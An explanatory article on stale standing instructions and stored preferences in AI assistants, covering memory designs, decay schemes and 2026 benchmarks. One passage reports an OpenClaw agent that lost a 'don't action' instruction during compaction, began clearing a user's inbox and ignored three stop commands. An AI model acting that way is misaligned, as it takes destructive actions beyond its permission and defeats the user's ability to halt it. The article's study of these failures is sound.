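# When standing instructions and stored preferences given to AI assistants should expire

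## What does it mean for a standing instruction to expire?

A standing instruction is a rule that a person gives an AI assistant for future occasions as well as the present task. "Summarise this email" is complete once the summary is written, whereas "answer my emails in French" applies until something ends it. OpenClaw's *Standing orders*, a page of documentation for a program that lets an AI model act on a user's behalf, contrasts such orders with prompting the agent for each task. In its example, the agent compiles and sends a weekly report every Friday, contacting the user only if something looks wrong. Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* compares this with the standing authority of a trustee, who has a continuous duty to act without waiting for an order.

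A stored preference is a like, dislike, habit or constraint of the user that the system keeps and applies later. The user may have stated it, or the system may have inferred it, sometimes wrongly. Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing* repeats a hypothetical case from Google in which a system sees hundreds of photographs of a man at a golf course and assumes that he loves golf, when he was only there for his son. Preferences that were true and then stopped being true are harder to catch than those that were never true.

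A woman tells her assistant "no meetings before 10" because she takes her child to school. The child leaves that school in July. She never mentions the rule again, and in October the assistant is still declining nine o'clock invitations. She is the principal, the person on whose behalf the assistant acts, and she has not withdrawn the rule. On the plainest reading, it has still expired, or lapsed, meaning that it lost its force because circumstances changed, without any new instruction from her. The stored rule is now stale, meaning that the assistant still stores and applies it although it no longer holds.

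She could also have told the assistant what to do with the rule. Typing "forget what I said about mornings" would have been revocation, the express withdrawal of an instruction by the person who gave it. "From now on, no meetings before 9" would have been supersession, in which a later rule replaces an earlier one on the same matter. "Put the auditors in at 8.30 on Thursday" would have been a one-off exception, and the old rule would have applied again on Friday. If an assistant treats the auditors' meeting as a new rule, it discards an instruction that she still wants. If it books five early meetings in a fortnight at her request and treats each as an exception, it may be overlooking good evidence that the rule no longer applies.

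In an intermediate case, she says something relevant but doesn't mention meetings. Suppose she remarks in September that her daughter now takes the bus. A human secretary would probably ask whether her mornings were now free. This is an implicit conflict, in which a later remark makes an earlier memory untrue without explicitly contradicting it. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 such conflicts, showed that a model can recognise a memory as outdated and still fail to act on the update.

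### How a stored rule reaches the model

A language model is a large set of numerical parameters that its developer fixes in training. Chatting with the model does not change them. An assistant "remembers" its user because software stores text outside the model and supplies it along with the new request. TecnoAndroid's *Claude e il dreaming*, on research by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares this memory to a notebook that the model can reread while its parameters stay unchanged.

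Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is a clear example because it keeps its instructions and notes in ordinary text files. Each session starts with an empty context, which is the text the model can read at one time. The software then loads the user's instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, along with an index of notes that Claude has written for itself from the user's corrections and preferences. Anthropic's *Give Claude context* compares the instruction file to the briefing someone would give a capable new teammate on the first morning. The comparison works if the teammate needs the briefing again every morning and the briefing stays the same until somebody edits it.

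A rule therefore has an effect only when the software loads it. Anthropic describes these files as "context, not enforced configuration", meaning that the model reads the rule and tries to follow it, but there is no guarantee that it will. The loading step also doesn't remove outdated rules. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the memory files until the user or Claude edits or deletes them. It could therefore delete the conversation in which the woman explained about the school run but keep the line "no meetings before 10".

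A standing instruction reads the same three years after the user wrote it. Software can attach a date, and Claude Code timestamps many of the notes that Claude writes. Users can also write separate rule files, which may have a short header. Claude Code reads only the header field that names the files the rule applies to, and ignores any other field without an error. If a user added an expiry date to the header, the rule would stay in force and the user would get no warning.

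A model may also make poor use of the dates it has. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents assume by default that the situation hasn't changed. Even with a timestamp on every message, none of the 18 models tested scored above 65 per cent at matching human judgements of when to check again, where guessing would score 50 per cent. *ChronoState* (2026) accordingly treats elapsed time as something the surrounding system should supply. But a reliable clock would give only the age of a rule, and "no meetings before 10" may be out of date after six months while "I am allergic to penicillin" may still hold after twenty years.

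### Obeying a dead rule, dropping a live one

Whether an instruction is in force depends on what the principal wants or has authorised, but whether the assistant applies it depends on what text the software has loaded. The assistant can therefore keep following an instruction that has lapsed or drop one that is still in force.

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, encountered the second error in her own inbox. She had asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". In a message that Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, she explained that her large inbox had triggered compaction, which condenses a long conversation to fit the model's limit, and that her instruction was lost in the process. The agent started clearing out old mail. Between 6.01 and 6.03 in the evening she told it three times to stop. It kept going, but she knew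 something was wrong.

The same incident may also have involved a rule that the user had meant to delete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes the director as saying that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find but may have missed one. A user who deletes a rule from one file can leave a copy in another.

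Anthropic warns that an instruction which exists only in the conversation may not survive compaction in Claude Code. It advises users to write the instruction into the main instruction file, which the software rereads from disk afterwards. This protects an instruction that is still needed, but it can also keep the instruction in effect long after anyone needs it.

An AI assistant can follow an outdated rule for months without anyone noticing. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling his AI research tool to bring him only peer-reviewed work. Much of the useful material in his field, AI and education, then began to appear as preprints and as white papers from AI companies. The tool kept filtering these out and never reported an error, because it was working as instructed. He writes that "the only symptom of a rule like that is an absence." Colleagues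 kept emailing him papers the tool should have found, but for a good while he took this as a sign of how well connected he was, and only later read the file containing the rule.

This is one man's account of one rule, and he cannot count the papers he never saw. But any filter or prohibition has the same problem. It removes things before the user sees them, so the user can't tell what is missing unless another source happens to show it. The woman with the free mornings, for example, has no list of the nine o'clock meetings she was never offered. Outdated rules that require an action are easier to notice. If nobody reads the Friday report anymore, it still arrives by email every week, and eventually a recipient asks why.

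A task with a visible goal also exposes bad notes fairly soon. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) reports an Anthropic experiment in which Claude played the video game *Pokémon Red* and kept notes. One note put a building on the wrong side of a mountain, which led Claude to fall off the same ledge three times and then walk back to the previous town. When the researchers had Claude compare its notes with the verbatim session log, it found the mistake, corrected the note and reached the next city in just under two thousand steps. The note had been wrong from the start, but a stale note can mislead in the same way. Unlike in Illingworth's case, the failure was easy to see because Claude did not reach its destination.

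Complaints are therefore a poor guide to which error is more common. Users will usually complain when an assistant drops a rule they still want, but they may see nothing to complain about when it follows a prohibition that no longer applies. A developer who adjusted an assistant only in response to complaints would probably make it keep rules for too long.

### Hazard rate and half-life

One way to judge how far to trust a rule when there has been no news about it is to use the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a still-valid instruction stops being valid. Suppose, for illustration, that rules about working hours lapse at a constant rate of 5 per cent a month. The probability that such a rule is still valid after *t* months is then e^(−0.05*t*). The half-life, the time by which half of these rules will have lapsed, is ln 2 divided by the hazard rate, or 0.693 / 0.05, which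 is about 14 months.

The assistant may have reason to keep following the rule after 14 months, because wrongly dropping it and wrongly obeying it rarely do equal harm. Suppose a meeting booked over the school run would hurt the woman nine times as much as a free nine o'clock slot left empty. If *p* is the probability that the rule still holds, dropping it has an expected harm of 9*p* and obeying it has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Obeying does less expected harm while *p* is above one in ten. At a lapse rate of 5 per cent a month, *p* falls to that level after 46 months. An assistant could therefore be right, given what it knows, to follow a rule for nearly three years after it has more likely than not lapsed. The calculation changes considerably if the assistant can ask her whether the instruction still stands (reconfirmation), which takes a few seconds of her attention.

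The weak part of this model is its constant rate, which implies that a three-year-old rule is exactly as likely to lapse next month as a new one. The school rule's hazard, by contrast, is close to zero during term and jumps at the end of the school year. Averages over many rules also mislead. If some rules are durable and others are short-lived, the short-lived ones lapse first, and the old rules that remain are disproportionately the durable kind. The measured hazard then falls with age even if no single rule has become less likely to lapse.

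### Changed facts, changed tastes and vanished reasons

Some stored items describe something about the user that is no longer true. Hindustan Times gives the example of a person who mentions training for a marathon, tears a knee ligament some months later, and never tells the chatbot, which goes on planning meals for a highly active person. A calendar, a cancelled race entry or one direct question would show that the fact has changed. There may be little point in storing a fact that the assistant can look up whenever it needs it. In the *Pokémon Red* experiment, as Qubit describes it, the newer model, Fable 5, wrote down strategies and rules but left out what the screen would show anyway, such as its money and position. The older Sonnet 3.7 recorded nearly everything, and its notes soon went out of date. It had one badge after about ten thousand steps, compared with four for Fable 5, although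 two models so far apart in age differ in much besides their note-taking.

A change in taste doesn't show up in a calendar or public record. In *Preference Change*, the philosophers Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish fundamental preferences from those derived from other preferences. Someone may prefer the smell of old books to an expensive perfume just because she likes it, with no further preference to justify it. If she stops liking it, an assistant can find out only by asking her or watching what she chooses. Watching is unreliable while the assistant still acts on the old preference, because a user who is recommended only jazz has few chances to show that she has tired of it.

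Strohmaier and Messerli discuss an opposing view from the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker, who argued in 1977 that basic preferences are stable and that apparent changes have another explanation. On this account, a person who gives up shoulder pads always wanted social distinction, and shoulder pads stopped providing it. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that being able to build such a model does not show that it is the right explanation. The dispute matters less for an assistant than one might expect, because the assistant cannot observe the underlying want directly in either case and must still find out whether to suggest the jacket.

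"No meetings before 10" fits neither description, because it is an order, which cannot become false, and it need not express any taste for late mornings. The woman gave it because she wanted to take her child to school, and because of where and when school began. It resembles a derived preference, which Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate with two lottery tickets. A person is indifferent between them until she learns that the left one has won, and then she wants that one, although her wish to win never changed. When the child leaves the school, the woman is as attached to her child as before, but the reason for the rule no longer applies. To detect this, somebody has to know the reason and check whether it still holds, and the four stored words do not include the reason.

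A rule can still apply after the original reason for it is gone. Strohmaier and Messerli mention a citizen who prefers democracy for its own sake and also because she believes it curbs corruption; she might keep the preference after losing the belief. The woman may likewise have found over the years that she works best in the quiet before 10. If so, an assistant that learned about the school in July and deleted the rule without asking would have removed a rule she still wanted.

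## How do today's assistants store preferences, and what makes them drop one?

Where the software stores an instruction such as "no meetings before 10" partly determines whether it outlasts its purpose. The instruction may be on a settings page that the user filled in, in a profile that a model rewrites from her chats, or in a file that nobody has opened for months. Companies often change these storage systems, and both OpenAI and Anthropic replaced theirs in the summer of 2026.

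### ChatGPT's three memory systems

OpenAI gave ChatGPT its first memory feature in April 2024. A user could type "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", and ChatGPT would add the trip to a list of saved memories. It updated the list only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as the word "remember". OpenAI admits in *Dreaming*, its announcement of the present system, that saved memories tend to become incorrect or irrelevant over time.

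In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process it calls dreaming. A model goes through the user's past chats and compiles what seems useful, whether or not the user asked ChatGPT to remember it. The process supplemented the saved list because OpenAI did not consider it good enough to work alone.

The third system, from June 2026, makes dreaming the basis of ChatGPT's memory and revises entries as time passes. "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. In OpenAI's example, a user back home in California wants take-out from somewhere still open. With a stale memory, ChatGPT replies that it is 5.19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and recommends a 24-hour McDonald's there. With the new memory, it suggests restaurants near the user's home.

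OpenAI claims a "substantial lift" on questions whose right answer changes with time, along with better recall of facts and better use of preferences. Its evidence is charts from its own tests, which compare the new system with the two earlier ones. The sample questions are about trips and parties, which have specific dates.

A user can correct or delete items in the memory summary that ChatGPT shows. But according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a fact completely requires removing the saved memory, the chat where the fact first came up, and any copies in other chats, files or connected apps. The button "Don't mention this again" reduces references to an item but leaves the source in place. The summary also omits some details, so ChatGPT could still have a rule about mornings stored for the woman even if she doesn't find it there.

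### Claude, Gemini and Copilot

Anthropic moved in nearly the opposite direction, replacing a single summary that a model rewrote every 24 hours with a list of short topic files that Claude updates during the chat. Anthropic announced the change in August 2026 in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, the next conversation starts with the new date. The user can read, edit or delete each topic, or tell Claude in a chat to change or forget something.

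Before the switch, deleting a chat also removed its contents from the summary, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Under the new system, the memory entries remain until somebody deletes them separately, so users who delete old chats don't also delete the preferences saved from them.

Google's Gemini gives users less to inspect, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time* (2026). Gemini once showed a list of memories, but an activity log of the user's prompts has largely replaced it. To remove an old rule, users may have to guess which chat it came from and delete the whole chat. They can also erase the entire log or ask Gemini to forget the detail. Custom instructions have their own page, where users can remove outdated ones directly.

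GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, is stricter about old entries in its programming assistant, Copilot. It deletes any stored fact or preference that goes unused for 28 days, though the timer may reset when Copilot checks an entry and uses it. Each stored fact about code cites the lines that support it, and Copilot uses the fact only if those lines still do. A stored preference may come with a quotation from the user, but Copilot has no equivalent way to check what the user wants now, and it "uses its best judgment".

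The documentation for VS Code, an editor in which programmers use Copilot, says that asking the agent to forget a cloud memory only downvotes it. To delete the memory permanently, the user has to go to the settings on GitHub.

### Who wrote the entry, and what can end it

These products mix several kinds of store, and the same rule can have a different lifespan in each.

| Kind of store | Who writes it | Examples | What ends or changes an entry |
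|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instructions | The user | ChatGPT's custom instructions, the instructions page in Gemini | The user edits or deletes it |
| Inferred profile | A model, from the user's chats | ChatGPT's memory summary, Claude's topics, Copilot's user preferences | ChatGPT revises it over time; Claude or the user edits it; Copilot deletes it after 28 days without use |
| An agent's own notes | The agent, while working or afterwards | Claude Code's automatic notes, the memories of OpenAI's programming assistant Codex | Claude or the user edits it; Codex passes over notes that have gone unused too long |
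| Instruction files | The user or a team | CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md | Somebody edits the file |

Instruction files are the most durable of these. Several other coding agents use AGENTS.md for the same purpose as CLAUDE.md. OpenAI's *Memories* advises Codex users, much as Anthropic does, to keep any rule that must always apply in AGENTS.md or in checked-in documentation. The rules people care about most are therefore kept in the store that has no ageing.

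Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* recommends that users periodically review their files and remove outdated or conflicting instructions. If two rules conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily, so adding a new rule below an old one doesn't reliably replace the old one. Claude Code can import AGENTS.md by reference, so that later edits carry over. It also has a command that pastes in a one-time copy, and a rule copied this way remains after a team deletes the original.

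An expiry date in a comment can fail the same way as one in a rule file's header. Claude Code strips certain comments from CLAUDE.md before the text reaches the model, so the model could miss an "only until July" that a person would see on opening the file.

Businesses that build their own agents have somewhat better records. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that traces each memory to the agent and session that wrote it, and developers can restore an earlier version. Someone who already suspects an entry can use the log to find out where it came from.

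### An expiry date on each item

The simplest way to make an entry lapse is to store an end date with it and have the software stop loading it after that date. Copilot's memory worked roughly like this when it entered public preview in January 2026. GitHub (2026) described memories as "automatically expired after 28 days" and did not mention extending that period when a memory was used.

If the woman gave her rule on 1 September, a fixed 28-day limit would end it on 29 September, in the middle of term. She would have to repeat it about once a month or find a nine o'clock meeting booked during the school run.

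The date can instead depend on what the entry says. *STALE*, the benchmark of implicit conflicts, includes a prompt that asks a model for the latest plausible date on which a statement still applies. The prompt tells the model to calculate the date if the user gave a duration, such as "for 6 weeks", to use common sense for a temporary condition, such as an urgent deadline, and to choose a date far in the future for a lasting change, such as moving to a new city or becoming vegetarian.

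"No meetings before 10" contains no duration, so a model following that prompt would probably treat it as lasting. If the user had said "no meetings before 10 until my daughter changes school in July", the model could have set the right expiry date. Choosing a date is harder when the user gives no hint, because a wrong date can end a rule the user still needs as easily as one they no longer need.

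### A relevance score that falls with disuse

Some systems let an entry's score fall while the entry goes unused, and reset the score at the next use. One simple version sets the score at 2^(−*d*/*h*), where *d* is the number of days since the last use and *h* is the half-life in days. With a half-life of 14 days and a cut-off of 0.25, the system drops an entry after 28 days without use.

GitHub's present rule has the same effect without a gradual score. When Codex consolidates its notes, it skips those it hasn't used for more than a set number of days and ranks the rest, first by how often it has used them. If it has never used a note, it counts from the day the note was written, so that new notes aren't skipped right away.

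This method can preserve the 10 o'clock rule after it is outdated. In October the assistant is still declining nine o'clock invitations, and each refusal counts as a use, so the rule keeps a high score. It would lapse only if nobody proposed an early meeting for four weeks, perhaps in August. That would happen to be right in her case, but wrong for a neighbour whose child returned to the same school in September.

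How long an entry goes unused depends mostly on how often an occasion for it comes up. A penicillin allergy may matter only once in several years. Even if occasions to use the entry arose at random once a year on average, the chance that the first would come more than 28 days after the user stated the allergy is e^(−28/365), or about 93 per cent. A rule that deletes entries after 28 days of disuse would therefore nearly always delete the warning before anyone needed it.

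GitHub's rule does less harm in a coding assistant, which meets a project's conventions often and can usually relearn a deleted one from the code. An assistant that plans meals or helps with medical forms has no similar source to relearn from. Its designer could exempt health and safety entries from decay, but somebody has to identify them, and the assistant has to have stored them. Claude does not store health information by default, so it keeps a gluten allergy in memory only if the user has turned on a setting for sensitive topics.

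### A start date and an end date

Zep, a commercial memory service for AI agents, stores facts as links in a graph, for example between a person and an employer. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes four timestamps on each link. Two record the fact's validity interval, which is when it began and stopped being true in the world. The other two record when the system stored the fact and when it marked the fact as no longer valid.

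Suppose the woman says on 5 October, "I've been free in the mornings since July." The system can date the end of the old rule to July while recording that it learned this in October. Somebody could then look up the invitations the assistant wrongly declined in between, which would be impossible if the system had overwritten the rule.

Zep uses a language model to compare each new fact with related stored ones. If two contradict each other over the same period, Zep marks the older fact as ending when the newer one began. Other products delete more readily. According to *GASim* (2026), Mem0 has a model choose whether to add, update or delete an entry or make no change, although a graph-based version keeps outdated links and marks them as invalid.

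*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes Yadav's product, MemStrata, which closes outdated entries without using the model to decide. It breaks a statement into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the service", "runs on port" and "8000". When a new statement has the same subject and relation but a different object, the software closes the old entry and links it to the new one. It ignores how similar the sentences are, because a contradiction may change only one number, while a paraphrase may change most of the words.

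"From now on, no meetings before 9" would work well under this scheme. The subject is still the woman, the relation is still her earliest meeting, and 9 replaces 10. "Put the auditors in at 8.30 on Thursday" is riskier, since careless extraction could record the exception as a new earliest time and close a rule that she still wants. If she remarks that her daughter now takes the bus, the new entry has a different subject and relation, so the old rule stays open. The method ends a rule when a new one replaces it, but a rule that lapses without a replacement gets no end date. Extraction is also less reliable with ordinary speech. Yadav reports that it worked on about 97 per cent of sentences built from templates but only about 44 per cent of messier ones.

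*PACMI* (2026) proposes linking each memory to the evidence and claims it rests on, which could handle the bus case. When new evidence undermines one memory, the software also downgrades those that depend on it. If the store had linked the 10 o'clock rule to the school run, the remark about the bus could have cast doubt on the rule. But the software would have needed that link beforehand, and the woman gave no reason for her rule.

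Systems also differ in how they handle closed entries. MemStrata searches only entries that are still valid. According to Zep's *Key Concepts*, Zep passes facts to the model with their date ranges. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticises Zep for ignoring time when it searches. The model may then receive both the old rule and the new one, and have to work out from the dates which to follow.

### Periodic rewriting by a model

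ChatGPT's dreaming and Claude's older daily summary are less structured. At intervals, a model reads recent chats and writes a new account of the user, which the assistant loads from then on. An entry disappears when the model leaves it out of a new account, and no single field or timer controls when this happens.

Rewriting is the most promising of these techniques for handling an implicit conflict. A model given both "my daughter takes the bus now" and "no meetings before 10, I do the school run" could infer that the user's mornings may be free. The two statements don't need to share a subject and relation, but the model does need enough of the conversation to infer why the remark matters.

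The same freedom makes it easier to lose a rule that still applies. A rewriting model might shorten "no meetings before 10" to "prefers later meetings", and the assistant would then treat the rule as a mere preference. The model might also leave the rule out because recent chats hadn't mentioned it, so the rule would again be lost through disuse. Yadav tested a version of MemStrata that merged similar entries to save space and found that it lost details needed for later questions. Merging entries is a different mechanism from rewriting a summary, but a summary also has to leave out detail.

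The Singapore trip is an easy case for a rewriting model because the entry includes the month, so the model needs only today's date to see that July is over. The rule about mornings has no date, and the woman never mentions the bus. A model could rewrite her profile every night and have no reason to change the rule, unless it got the evidence some other way. ChatGPT can draw on connected apps such as Gmail, so it might find that evidence in an email from the new school.

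## How often do AI agents act on instructions and facts that no longer hold?

How often an assistant acts on an outdated rule depends on how many of its stored rules have lapsed, how often a lapsed rule bears on a request, and how often the assistant then follows it. The 2026 experiments measure only the last of these. Researchers write an outdated memory, give it to a model and set a task in which it matters, so a failure rate of 75 per cent applies only to such tasks, not to all requests. For example, if one request in fifty touched a lapsed rule, a frequency none of the experiments estimates, and the assistant followed the rule three times in four, 1.5 per cent of all requests would go wrong.

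### Implicit conflicts in STALE

*STALE*, the benchmark of implicit conflicts from May 2026, covers more than 100 everyday topics. In one scenario, a user talks about biking to work every day and months later mentions breaking a leg playing basketball. A language model wrote the pairs of remarks, and human experts reviewed and edited them. The researchers put the two remarks in separate chats, among many unrelated ones, in a history of up to 150,000 tokens (word fragments).

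In half of the 400 scenarios, both remarks concern the same attribute of the user. For example, someone who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one attribute affects another. The broken leg is news about the user's health, but it implies that the user can't cycle to work. "My daughter takes the bus now" would undermine "no meetings before 10" in the same indirect way.

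Each scenario has three prompts. The first is a direct question about whether the old fact still holds, such as "does the user still commute by cycling?" The second is a loaded question based on the assumption that it does, such as "Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?" The third is an open request, such as one for a commuting plan for the week, that mentions neither the bike nor the leg, so the model has to allow for the injury without being reminded.

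The table shows the percentage of questions that some of the systems answered correctly. LightMem and CUPMEM are memory systems that both ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model.

| Question | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | LightMem | CUPMEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same attribute, direct | 30.0 | 35.0 | 76.0 | 92.0 | 52.5 | 91.0 |
| Same attribute, loaded | 0.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 30.0 | 1.0 | 78.0 |
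| Same attribute, open | 11.0 | 29.0 | 39.0 | 71.0 | 23.5 | 32.0 |
| Knock-on, direct | 9.5 | 9.0 | 42.0 | 69.0 | 21.5 | 89.0 |
| Knock-on, loaded | 0.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 14.0 | 0.5 | 75.0 |
| Knock-on, open | 1.5 | 17.0 | 23.0 | 55.0 | 7.5 | 43.0 |
| Overall | 8.7 | 15.7 | 31.3 | 55.2 | 17.8 | 68.0 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best model without an added memory system, but it failed on nearly half of the questions. When the old and new facts concerned the same attribute, it recognised in 92 per cent of cases that the old fact no longer held, but resisted the loaded question in only 30 per cent.

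The researchers put each question to Gemini in a separate call, so its conflicting answers came from different conversations, and it had to detect the change each time. The word "still" in the direct question is almost an instruction to look for a change. The loaded question asks for a maintenance plan, which the model can write without checking anything, and writing it is the quickest way to be helpful.

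Two further results support this explanation. LightMem retrieved the new evidence in 77.5 per cent of cases for both direct and loaded questions. When it had that evidence, it failed on 56 per cent of the direct questions and 99 per cent of the loaded ones, so poor retrieval cannot explain the difference. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, told GPT-5.5 to check replies to a sample of loaded questions for outdated assumptions, and it caught the assumption every time.

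The 30 per cent figure may make Gemini look somewhat worse than it is. In ordinary use, a person who says "since I ride my bike every day" is giving newer evidence than the remark about the leg, which may have healed. Some of the knock-on conflicts are also debatable. In one, a user who has settled into life in Portland later finds that dry heat has driven a bark scorpion indoors and into a boot. The benchmark's answer is that the user has left Portland, but a careful human assistant might ask whether the user is on holiday.

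### Judging old entries when news arrives

Adding a memory system to GPT-4o-mini mostly made no difference or lowered its score. Zep and Mem0 can both retire or update old entries, but the model scored 6.0 per cent with Zep and 8.3 per cent with Mem0, slightly below the 8.7 per cent it scored when given the chats directly instead.

LightMem's records show that it often found outdated entries but rarely marked them for updating. As each new remark came in, the software looked up the three most closely related entries. These included the outdated entry in 60.5 per cent of cases, but the system marked only 3.3 per cent of those outdated entries as needing an update. It then stored the new remark next to the old one, leaving the contradiction to be resolved later.

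*STALE* presents a prototype, CUPMEM, that reviews stored entries when new information about the user arrives, before a later question depends on them. It extracts what has changed and searches for old entries that the change could affect, including entries on other subjects. After an injury, for example, it checks travel habits as well as health. A language model then decides whether to keep each old entry, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the current state as unknown. When the user later asks something, the system uses only active entries as current facts. If the question assumes an entry that is no longer active, the system rejects that assumption and answers from the active ones.

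If the woman mentioned the bus, such a system could consider her working hours as well as her daughter's transport, and mark her availability before 10 as unknown. The assistant would then have a reason to ask her, which it doesn't have while the rule is stored as valid.

CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent. About four-fifths of the improvement came from direct and loaded questions. On open requests, GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM scored 32 and 43 per cent, well below the 71 and 55 per cent that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored with no memory system. People make open requests, such as asking for a plan for the week, far more often than they ask whether a stored fact is out of date.

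### A correct memory and an unchanged plan

Sun and He suggest that open requests are so hard to check because a plan can depend on an outdated belief without stating it. A common way to catch errors is to break a draft reply into its claims and compare each with the evidence. But an assistant that plans the woman's week with every first meeting at 10 leaves the mornings empty without making a false claim. With this method, GPT-5.5 identified the outdated assumption in 88 per cent of replies to direct questions and 38 per cent of replies to open requests. Showing it examples or asking it to reason step by step lowered the latter figure to 13 per cent.

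Their system, StateAuditor, also works in the opposite direction, listing what has changed about the user and testing the draft against each change. If the user has moved from Seattle to Austin, it checks whether a list of weekend ideas still depends on them living in Seattle, even if the list never names the city. A language model generates the candidate changes, and ordinary code then confirms that each quotation used as evidence appears in a stored entry and that the new entry is later than the old one.

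These experiments also tested a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, on *STALE*. It scored 39.5 per cent when working from retrieved excerpts, and the full audit and repair raised this to 73.6 per cent. The lower score is not directly comparable with Gemini 3.1 Pro's, because Gemini had the whole history to read, while the excerpts contained both the old and the new remark in only 58 per cent of cases. Sonnet 5 still did worse on loaded questions than on direct ones. With same-attribute conflicts, it answered 61.5 per cent of direct questions correctly and 21.5 per cent of loaded ones.

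The full version of the audit rewrote 80 per cent of replies that had no conflict to fix, mostly by adding a question to confirm some fact about the user. Three judge models rated between 56 and 94 per cent of those questions unnecessary. A version that repaired clear errors but asked no questions rewrote only 3 per cent of such replies, and its *STALE* score fell by just over one point, to 72.3 per cent. The audit brought no gain on a harder set of 120 scenarios. The code that verifies quotations and dates also failed to catch any of the 290 test cases in which the evidence was genuine and correctly dated but the later remark didn't replace the earlier one.

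### When an old memory is worse than none

An assistant with no memory would have booked meetings during the woman's school run in May, but it would have offered her nine o'clock meetings in October. Whether stored memory does more harm than good depends on how much of it is outdated and how readily the assistant follows the outdated part.

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as an inequality. Let ξ be the chance that the system retrieves the outdated entry, η the chance that it then acts on it, and *b* the benefit of the current information in the memory. The outdated entry adds ξη to the error rate, so the system does worse than one with no memory when ξη is greater than *b*. If an outdated entry is retrieved 80 per cent of the time and followed 90 per cent of those times, it adds 0.72 to the error rate, and *b* must exceed 0.72 for the memory to help.

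In one study's main test, an agent works through a stream of tasks in which the right method depends on hidden conditions, and those conditions reverse partway through. After the reversal, an agent whose memory kept every entry succeeded in 21.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 30.9 per cent for an agent with no memory. A memory that replaced old entries with the latest successful method also scored 21.0 per cent. Because it stored only successes, an outdated entry stayed until the agent succeeded with a different method. A music service that recommends only jazz has a similar problem, since it has little chance to learn that a listener's taste has changed.

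TEPA, their own system, reached 95.0 per cent by withdrawing entries that had stopped working. For each entry, it counts successes *s* and failures *f*, estimates reliability as (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2), and withdraws the entry if the estimate drops below 0.3 after at least five observations. An entry with eight successes would remain after 20 failures in a row under that test alone, so TEPA also withdraws an entry when about a third or fewer of its recent uses have succeeded.

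In this test, fixed programs, not a language model, chose the actions, and every entry was correctly labelled with its subject. The 95 per cent result shows that the bookkeeping works under those conditions. In a separate test, where a language model answered questions about changing facts, TEPA only matched simply keeping the latest entry. TEPA also needs to find out when an action has failed, but an assistant that declines a nine o'clock invitation the woman would have accepted gets no sign of its mistake.

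Language models follow outdated notes when they have no other information. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave four small models from the Qwen3 family tasks such as booking a user's usual airline when the stored airline was out of date. The models used the outdated value 92 to 100 per cent of the time. They had no way to tell that it was outdated, which is also true of an assistant whose user never mentions the change.

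More surprisingly, an outdated note could mislead the largest model even when the prompt also contained the current value, such as a calendar entry giving the right meeting room. The three larger models ignored a plain outdated note. But when the researchers made the note look more recent than the calendar entry and harder to recognise as a note, the largest model chose the wrong room in nearly every case. It could read the dates correctly, and used the information with the later date. A profile that a model rewrites every night might contain such notes if the software dated an old preference by its latest rewrite rather than when the user expressed it.

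*Fortunate Recall* (2026) found that AI memory systems passed 75.8 per cent of questions when the retrieved memories were clean and 6.0 per cent when they included harmful outdated content. If π is the share of questions with such content, the expected pass rate is 0.758(1 − π) + 0.060π. This gives 57 per cent for Mem0, where π was 0.27, and 70 per cent for a system that lowered π to 0.08. The observed gap between the two was 12 points, close to the predicted 13. Outdated content may not explain the whole drop from 75.8 to 6.0 per cent, because the questions that attract it may be harder anyway.

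Deleting more aggressively can remove correct facts along with wrong ones. In *StaleBench* (2026), when a capable model edited its own store, a reader using that store answered 98.0 per cent of questions correctly, and the model lost every version of only 1.3 per cent of facts. A smaller model deleted entries it should have kept. The editing also depended on finding the old entry. When a new statement used a short form of someone's name, the search often missed the entry under the full name, and the outdated fact stayed.

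### A withdrawn prohibition that nobody rechecks

A memory may include a link to its source document so that an agent can check whether the document has changed. An agent with many memories can't follow every link before every decision. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) examines which links agents follow.

In the main scenario, an agent advising a business inherits six one-line memories. According to one, a targeted discount harmed customer retention and must not be used again. On day 68, a newer record withdraws that prohibition, but the memory stays the same. On day 76, the agent may read the source records for two of the six memories. If one of them is the discount memory, the agent also receives the newer record. On day 79, a competitor's second price cut makes the now-permitted discount tempting, and the agent has to decide what to do.

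In 77.3 per cent of episodes, the agents followed the prohibition even though it no longer applied. The rate was 74.7 per cent both in a repeat with new wording and in a second scenario about choosing a supplier. The test covered six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Ten other models erred less often, in 63 per cent of episodes.

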